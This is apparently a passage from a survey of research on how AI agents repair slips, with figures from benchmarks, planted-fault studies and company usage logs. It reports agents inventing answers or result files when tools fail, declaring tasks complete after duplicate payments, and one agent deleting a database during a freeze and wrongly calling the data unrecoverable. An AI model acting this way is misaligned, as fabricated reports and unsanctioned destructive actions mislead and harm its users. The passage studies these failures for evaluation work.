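Duan and colleagues collected 1,259 runs by agents that operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, and marked 1,403 slips in them. Two language models annotated each run separately, and three researchers then checked every annotation. For each slip, they also wrote down what the record would have to contain for it to count as repaired. A slip is repaired when the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone, even if the agent doesn't finish the task.

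By this definition, agents repaired 659 of 1,202 slips (54.8%) in desktop tasks and 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks without outside help. The median repair took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the longest took 78 and 48 steps. The last column of the table shows the number of unrepaired slips per run.

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Slips | Repaired | Unrepaired slips per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
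| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share of its slips than Kimi K2.5, but Kimi left slightly fewer unrepaired because it made fewer overall. That difference is too small to show which agent is better. A repair rate can't rank agents by itself, because an agent can raise its rate by making more slips that it can easily fix.

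The counting rules have the same effect. If an agent repairs a slip and then makes it again, Duan and colleagues count a new slip. An agent that clicks the wrong field five times and corrects itself each time is therefore counted as making five repairs. An agent also has no chance to repair a slip on its last step.

Duan and colleagues also ask whether agents learn from their repairs. After an agent had repaired one slip, it repaired 76.0% of later slips of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of later slips of a different type. They infer that experience with the first repair helps with the second. The difference may also arise because some types of slip are easy to fix, so an agent that fixed one will usually fix the next. An agent that had learned from the first repair might not have repeated the slip.

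### Repaired slip or rescued run?

In TRAVERSE, by contrast, recovery means that a run passes despite a marked mistake, as 30.5% of such runs did. Duan and colleagues would count the invoice agent's first mistake, the bad matching, as repaired because the agent replaced the matches. Rahman and colleagues would not say the agent recovered, because the credit note later caused the run to fail.

The 30.5% and the 54.8% for desktop tasks come from different agents and tasks, so the definition alone doesn't explain the gap. Comparing the definitions within one dataset is cleaner. Duan and colleagues don't say how many of their 727 runs with a slip completed the task, but their averages imply about 36%, if runs that repaired only some of their slips repaired roughly half. The recovery rate for these runs is therefore 52% if we count repaired slips and about 36% if we count completed runs.

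Runs with several slips account for much of this difference. An agent that repairs nine slips and misses one has a repair rate of 90%, yet may well fail. In the dataset, agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they repaired every slip, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Repairing only some slips apparently didn't help, as we would expect if one unrepaired slip is enough to spoil a task. But a run with only some slips repaired must contain at least two, so these runs may also have been harder. Agents also failed 40% of the runs in which they repaired every marked slip, so the annotators can't have marked everything that went wrong.

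A high repair rate among successful runs shows less than it seems to about why they succeeded. Snorkel AI classified about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs by eight models for *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover*. Passed tasks had 2.09 errors on average and failed tasks 2.71, and agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in passed tasks. Snorkel AI concludes that the ability to recover from errors, not to avoid them, separates success from failure. But a run can hardly pass with an important error still in place, so the 95% is largely a result of counting only runs that passed. Failed tasks also had 30% more errors, so avoiding errors may matter too.

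### Planting the fault

All of these figures depend on someone spotting the slip in a log. If the agent misread a document, the annotator may misread it too and miss the slip. Researchers can avoid this by planting a fault themselves, because they then know where it is. They can also run the same task without the fault to see what the agent would have done anyway.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) planted one fault per run in 24 tasks involving simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. Six models produced 1,920 runs. Three of the four kinds of fault gave the agent an error message, because a tool timed out, had disappeared, or had a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the tool returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. A language model that didn't know which runs had a fault judged whether the agent had treated the result as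 a problem.

| Planted fault | Treated as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value, no error message | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Labelled records of ordinary runs can't supply the first row. Agents reported a problem in about a quarter of cases where nothing was wrong. If they raise false alarms as often when there is a fault, they detect only about 44% of the wrong values, compared with 88% of the faults that come with a message. Adding a line to the instructions telling the agent to check every result made no difference.

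Kraishan counts a run as recovered if it ends in the same state as the same model's own fault-free run, but two fault-free runs end in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, only the missing-tool fault clearly lowered recovery. A tester who assumed that agents always succeed without a fault would have blamed all four faults for failures that mostly come from ordinary variation between runs.

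Runs with a wrong value usually ended in the normal state, but the agent may still have misinformed the user. A wrong value that the agent only reads changes what it tells the user but leaves the database as it would otherwise be. For example, the agent might report the wrong balance without changing the account.

Agents recovered from faults about equally often whether they noticed them (55.6% of runs) or not (55.7%). Comparing only runs with the same fault, Kraishan found a modest benefit from noticing, but part of it came from differences between models. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts and changed course 10.4 points more often, but recovered equally often.

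An agent that can't repair a fault can still admit it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a test with 30 tasks and nine types of fault, in which agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases. In 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault, they gave a confident final answer that they had never obtained. Admitting that the data is unavailable and inventing a figure both count as failed recoveries, but a person who knows the data is unavailable can do something about it.

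### The same error, told differently

The repair rate also depends on the harness. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models on three kinds of failed tool call, each with a different correct response. The agent should retry after a dropped connection, correct an invalid argument, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

The researchers kept the explanation and advice the same and changed only where they appeared in the conversation. When permission was missing, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly 95% of the time with the ordinary error message. When the harness deleted the failed call from the record and attached a note about it to the user's request, the model stopped 2% of the time. When the harness kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time.

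Stronger wording didn't help. When the failed call was deleted, a smaller Llama model called a tool again in all 60 cases despite the sentence "Do not call any tool again." But without the two Llama models, the difference between the two placements of the note almost vanished, and one Qwen model did worse with the new message.

Woo and colleagues then built the new message into the software that runs the model. On one public test of tool faults, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for large ones. On Kraishan's tasks, it had no measurable effect. When a data service refused access to a real coding agent using the new message, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the message, two Qwen models reported the problem in 67% and 50% of their runs, and wrote a file of invented results in 33% and 50%. Each model had only six tasks, so the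 percentages are rough.

This result makes it hard to treat a model's repair rate as a fixed property. It also limits what we can learn about agents' own slips from planted tool faults. An error message signals that something has failed, but the invoice agent had no signal that a credit note isn't a debt.

### Starting from someone else's wreck

Another type of experiment begins after the slip. In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long memories, took Terminal-Bench tasks that the weak model gpt-4o-mini had failed and had stronger agents continue from the files it left behind. The stronger agents scored 11.2% on average, compared with 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had ranked first on Terminal-Bench with 34.8%, fell to third, and GPT-5, which had scored 20.2% there, came first.

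Part of the drop probably comes from how Letta selected tasks. It kept only tasks that gpt-4o-mini had failed, which are likely to be harder than average, and appears to compare the results with scores on the full test. Task selection is a weaker explanation for the change in ranking. Letta also tested whether agents benefit from information about the earlier agent's actions. Agents did best when they received only the files the earlier agent left, worse when they also received a summary of its actions, and worst when they received the full record.

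This seems to contradict Woo and colleagues, whose agents did at least as well, and often better, when the failed call stayed in the record. The difference may come from the amount of history. One failed call shows the agent what not to repeat, but the full record of a weaker model's confused run also contains a lot of bad reasoning.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, tested whether trying again, checking the result or handing over to another agent worked best from 12 failed states in the same benchmark. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each tried every action eight times from each state, for 864 attempts in total. The researchers then checked how often two separate batches of attempts had the same best action. A tester might take high agreement as a sign of a reliable result. The table shows the results when the first batch had one attempt per action.

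| Model | Batches agreed on the best action | Chosen action succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.6% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.4% | 8.3% |

Luna had the most agreement between its batches and the least success. The batches agreed only because all three actions failed in both, so the actions tied for first each time.

Even without such ties, you can't tell from a list of winners how often any action succeeds. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. If an agent tries each once, the first wins alone with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. If the success rates are 20% and 10% instead, these probabilities are the same (0.2 × 0.9 = 18% and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%). Xu and colleagues prove that the two cases produce the same pattern of winners however often the agent tries, so telling them apart requires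 the success rates.

However, the success rates in this experiment are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 repairs slips, because the model failed to follow the required format in 487 of the 864 attempts. The study also ranks actions rather than agents, so it doesn't show whether agents that repair more slips also finish more tasks.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, saved 200 runs at the moment when a monitoring program detected that the agent was stuck or reasoning badly. From each saved state, they let one copy of the agent continue alone and gave another copy a piece of advice. The advice raised the share of runs that got back on track within ten steps from 33.5% to 60.5%. The final score was better with the advice in 74 of the 200 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25.

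Because both copies start from the same state, the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference. More local repairs led to better results, but in half of the pairs the advice didn't change the final score. The program that gave the advice also judged whether the agent was back on track, though people agreed with its judgment in 81.8% of the cases they checked.

### When the repair does the damage

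Using a repair rate means assuming that a repair attempt can at worst waste steps. *Bench2Robust* (2026) builds this assumption into its planted faults. When a tool in that test reports a timeout, the service has never carried out the request, so the agent can safely try again. In real use, the service may have carried out the request and lost only the reply. If the request was a payment to a supplier, an agent that tries again pays twice.

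In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested this with six simulated services, including billing, email and social media posts. A hidden ledger recorded what actually happened. Li told nine models to perform every action exactly once and ran 25,930 attempts. The table gives the results for the six strongest models.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
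|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

In the first case, the agents checked whether the payment or post existed, found it, and didn't repeat it. In the second case, they checked, found nothing, and sent the request again while the original was still on its way. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate, because they hadn't waited long enough. GPT-6 Astra did best in this case, with duplicates in 25% of runs. In the third case, the agent had no reason to suspect a problem.

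Li proves that better checking can't solve the second case unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. If a request is lost, the agent has to send it again at some point to finish the task. A delayed request looks the same to the agent until it arrives, so if the delay is longer than the agent waits before resending, the action happens twice.

The service has to provide the remedy. An idempotency key is a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the service ignores any repeat with the same label. When Li let every service accept such keys, the agents used them almost every time, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

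The agents were also more careful when they could not check their past actions. If a service offered no lookup, the strong models mostly asked a human operator, and only 13% of the actions happened twice. If it did offer one, they relied on it, and 28% to 31% happened twice. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete.

### What makes a slip irreversible

Whether anyone can undo a slip depends partly on the agent's surroundings. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how an agent deleted a man's database during a period when it was supposed to change nothing, then told him the data was gone for good. He tried to restore it anyway and succeeded. Deleting data is much less serious when there is a backup. A harness that saves copies of files can therefore make some slips reversible without making the agent more accurate, though it can't reverse others, such as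 sending an email that somebody has already read.

Slips like these also limit how much repair can achieve. In the earlier example, agent B slips on 4% of its steps and repairs 95% of those slips. If one slip in a hundred can't be undone, B would still make a fatal slip on 0.04% of its steps even if it learned to repair all the others, and would complete only 67% of 1,000-step tasks without one. To do better, it would have to slip less often or ask before taking a step it can't undo.

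### Should severity have its own count?

The argument for counting irreparable slips separately is that a repair rate gives the same weight to a bad match in a worksheet and a second payment. Repair also does not always erase the harm. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. The surgical researchers also separated major events from minor ones before they looked at compensation. The audit of TRAVERSE found that agents sometimes do irreversible damage in runs that pass.

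One objection is that severity is hard to judge beforehand. The researchers in the operating theatres expected no serious consequences from any single minor event, yet the number of minor events was linked to deaths. They would have missed this link if they had recorded only severe events. The severity of a deletion also depends on whether a backup exists, which the person marking the log may not know.

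A bigger practical problem is that irreversible damage is rare. If one agent causes it in 0.5% of its runs and another in 1%, a tester would need about 4,700 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few tests are that large. Ordinary slips are common enough that testers can compare agents on them with a few hundred runs. For the same reason, airlines study undesired aircraft states instead of waiting for accidents.

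Reversibility is easier to record than severity because it only requires knowing whether the agent or anyone else could restore the earlier state. Li's ledger shows that a program can record some of this without a judge. It gives each run one mark for finishing the task and another for finishing it without any action happening too often, counting actions the agent later undid. A firm can then decide how much a second copy of a newsletter matters compared with a second transfer of €50,000.

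## Failure rates in everyday use

Nobody plants faults in ordinary office work, and few firms keep a complete record of what an agent did. A company that wants to know how well agents do its own staff's work has to read the logs. The clearest sign of a failure there is usually a person stepping in to interrupt the agent, correct it, redo the work or refuse the result. AI companies published several sets of such figures in 2026, mostly about programming and their own research.

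### How OpenAI counts success

In the method OpenAI described in September, an AI classifier examines researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI then groups the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects.

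In November, OpenAI published success rates up to October.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

It is unclear whether "success" in this table includes tasks in which a person steered the agent. In September, OpenAI counted such tasks as successful, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. In November, it wrote that agents complete tasks "on their own". If the 35% covers only unaided work, and people still steer at least half of the successes, agents would finish 70% or more of these tasks when help is allowed. If the 35% includes steered runs, agents finish less than 18% of them alone. These two rates differ by a factor of four only because help counts as failure in one of them.

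The rates also vary widely by kind of work. Three of the rates below come from OpenAI. The rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the other two come from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

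| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Because success rates differ this much between kinds of task, the average depends on which tasks people delegate. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, it would succeed 52% of the time. If three quarters were monitoring, it would succeed 65.5% of the time without having improved. OpenAI warns that such a shift may explain part of the rise since March. However, OpenAI also said in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work. If the tasks within each length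 group also became harder, the rates understate how much the agents improved.

### Minutes or hours?

Google published a similar chart in October, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, although agents are automating some components while people remain involved. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this risk assessment is one of three that Google added for the new model.

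In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared both companies' charts with forecasts based on benchmarks. He estimated the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are better than Google's.

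The benchmark estimates are roughly six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's. Naam gets them from a rule of thumb about the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR tested, a five-point increase on this index was associated with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam also says that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, overestimates the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold.

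OpenAI's two October rates allow a rough check on Naam's 16-minute figure. We can take the middle of each group, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, and draw the Weibull curve from the earlier discussion of hazard rates through the two points. This gives a shape parameter of about 0.43, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes, before any adjustment. Naam's figure is therefore plausible, but it is sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 18 minutes, longer even though the agents did worse.

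The gap between minutes and hours has several possible causes besides weak agents. One is that the task lengths may be based on people who work at different speeds. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a task it lists as 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors over two and a half hours. Naam replies, correctly, that his gaps exceed tenfold, but a tenfold correction would shrink the 33-fold gap to about 3 and the 41-fold gap to about 4. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, agents would close the remaining gap in seven to nine months, compared with almost two years for the full gap. Nobody has measured the right correction for these tasks, and ten is the upper end of the range.

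Vague and impossible requests have a large effect on the 80% horizon. METR's tasks are well specified, but a researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in another team's system. If one request in ten were impossible, the agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve above, that shortens the 80% horizon from about 10 minutes to about 2. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, and any real agent would have no 80% horizon. A classifier that wrongly marks good work as failed has the same effect. Naam was therefore right to adjust OpenAI's figure, although the result depends heavily on the size of the adjustment.

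Splitting up work distorts the task lengths recorded in usage logs. A researcher with a two-day job may give an agent ten small pieces of it, checking each one and deciding what comes next. The log then contains ten short tasks and does not show whether the agent could have done the whole job. By mid-October, according to iXBT, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at peak times, so some division of labour is probably routine. People may also keep the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, which raises the success rate, or write scripts for the easy ones, which lowers it.

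Naam's benchmark figures of six and nine hours are also a problem, because they are extrapolations, not measurements. The longest 80% horizon he mentions from METR's chart is four hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's adjusted figure and about 27 times Google's. These gaps are still very large, especially since the companies' staff were using newer models.

Naam also claims that the gap keeps growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The published rates for March give an 80% horizon of about 3 minutes by the same rough method, and a 50% horizon of about 35 minutes. Both horizons therefore doubled about every four months between March and October, close to METR's 131 days. Naam could still be right about the summer if most of the gain came before June, and some of the forecasts he criticises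 assume faster growth than METR's trend. But the evidence that the horizons are far too short is stronger than the evidence that they are growing too slowly.

### What an interruption records

The most detailed public data on people intervening in agents' work come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse Claude Code sessions and about a million individual tool calls by customers who build their own agents on its models. In Claude Code, a turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes in early January, up from 25 minutes in the autumn.

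New users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent failed experienced users more often. Anthropic attributes the difference to how the two groups supervise the agent. New users tend to approve each action before the agent takes it, so they can stop a bad one without interrupting. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% among users with 750. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks.

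Many interruptions have nothing to do with a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 of them.

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step in person | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

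The first two reasons, which account for about half of the interruptions, might indicate a slip by the agent, though context may be missing because the user didn't mention it at the start. The last three are not evidence of a slip, and the remaining third of the interruptions had other causes.

The agent also stops by itself. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks these pauses outnumber interruptions. In 35% of the pauses Anthropic sorted, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches. In 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% it sought approval before an action. A measure that counts every human contribution as a failure would penalise the agent for all of these. On that measure, the agent that deleted the only copy of the March receipts would have scored worse if it had asked first.

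The trend in human interventions can depend on whether they are counted per session or per turn. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that staff are granting the agent more independence and getting better results. But shorter sessions alone could produce the whole fall. If people always intervene in 9% of turns, a 60-turn session contains 5.4 interventions and a 37-turn session contains 3.3. The doubled success rate makes real improvement more likely, although Claude judged both how difficult the sessions were and whether they succeeded.

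Interventions also depend on somebody watching. In the customers' data, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. A long, difficult run may contain few corrections because nobody was following it closely. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of all the tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure includes calls that were not mistakes. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, 55% of runs of 100 calls would include at least one (1 − 0.992^100). They probably bunch in certain kinds of work, so the true share is likely to be lower.

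In the invoice run, an intervention count can include a harmless slip and miss the only one that matters. Suppose a clerk sees the agent match payments by amount at step 5 and tells it to use the invoice numbers. The log records one intervention, although the agent would have noticed this slip by itself one step later. If the clerk then stops watching and the agent enters the credit note as a debt, nobody intervenes and the count stays at one.

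If the manager finds the wrong total a week later and corrects it by hand, the session log won't show that either. OpenAI's researchers have the same problem. TechRadar reports that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A classifier with access only to the session may record that work as a success before anyone finds the mistakes.

### Code that passes the tests and is still turned down

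Programmers step in more formally, through code review. Before a change enters a shared project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) either accepts it or asks for changes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) used this kind of review to test whether work that passes SWE-bench Verified is usable.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests reject good work. Such rejections seem rare, since they turned up in only one of the 27 tasks those changes covered.

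The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, which their projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. A rejection is therefore a noisy sign of failure. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

After this correction, the share of tasks on which the maintainers would accept a model's change was on average 24 percentage points lower than the model's benchmark score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the correction, the gap is 35 points. The correction accounts for maintainers sometimes being too strict, but not for them being too lenient. If they also accept some bad changes, the corrected scores are too high.

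A count of rejections gives equal weight to a broken program and a badly named variable, so the reasons for rejection matter as much as the number. Some changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and the automatic tests had missed this. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which a pass-or-fail test can't measure.

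Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. In everyday use, many of these rejections would become a single round of correction, which Anthropic counts as an intervention. METR also looked at how far each change had got towards being acceptable. Even when every change above 80% counted as a success, scores were roughly half of the benchmark's, so small flaws don't explain most of the gap.

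METR is less sure whether the gap is widening. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR kept only the models that were the best of their time. The study's newest model is also more than a year old. The changes were small, and the original human versions averaged about 17 lines. The tasks in METR's *Research Update: Towards Reconciling Slowdown with Time Horizons* (2025), which took maintainers 1.3 hours on average, needed changes of over 500 lines. Larger changes give a reviewer more to object to, so the gap for long tasks may be wider than 24 points.

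### What logs and tests each leave out

Usage records contain requests that no test designer would write. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often tied to other tasks, goals shift while people work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did the job well. An automatically checked test has to remove most of these complications.

Usage records also show how much failure people will tolerate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. An agent that fails on more than half of the longer tasks can evidently still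 be worth having if its failures are easy to spot and its user can start another run, but the same failure rate would be intolerable in an agent that pays suppliers.

Company records can't show which of two agents is better. Each task appears once, usually with one agent, which someone chose because they expected it to succeed. From a single attempt, nobody can calculate pass^k (the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts) or tell a weak agent from a hard task. Companies also define success differently and keep the tasks confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Tests avoid these problems by giving every agent the same task from the same starting point, as many times as needed.

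ShellBench partly combines the two by building fixed tasks from real requests, but it can't include the employee who would have answered the agent's question at step 4 or stopped it at step 8. A company could include that person by replaying old tasks from its logs with several agents and supplying the employee's original answers only when an agent asks for them. It could then report how many tasks each agent finished alone, how many it finished after asking a question, and how many mistakes the employee found only afterwards.
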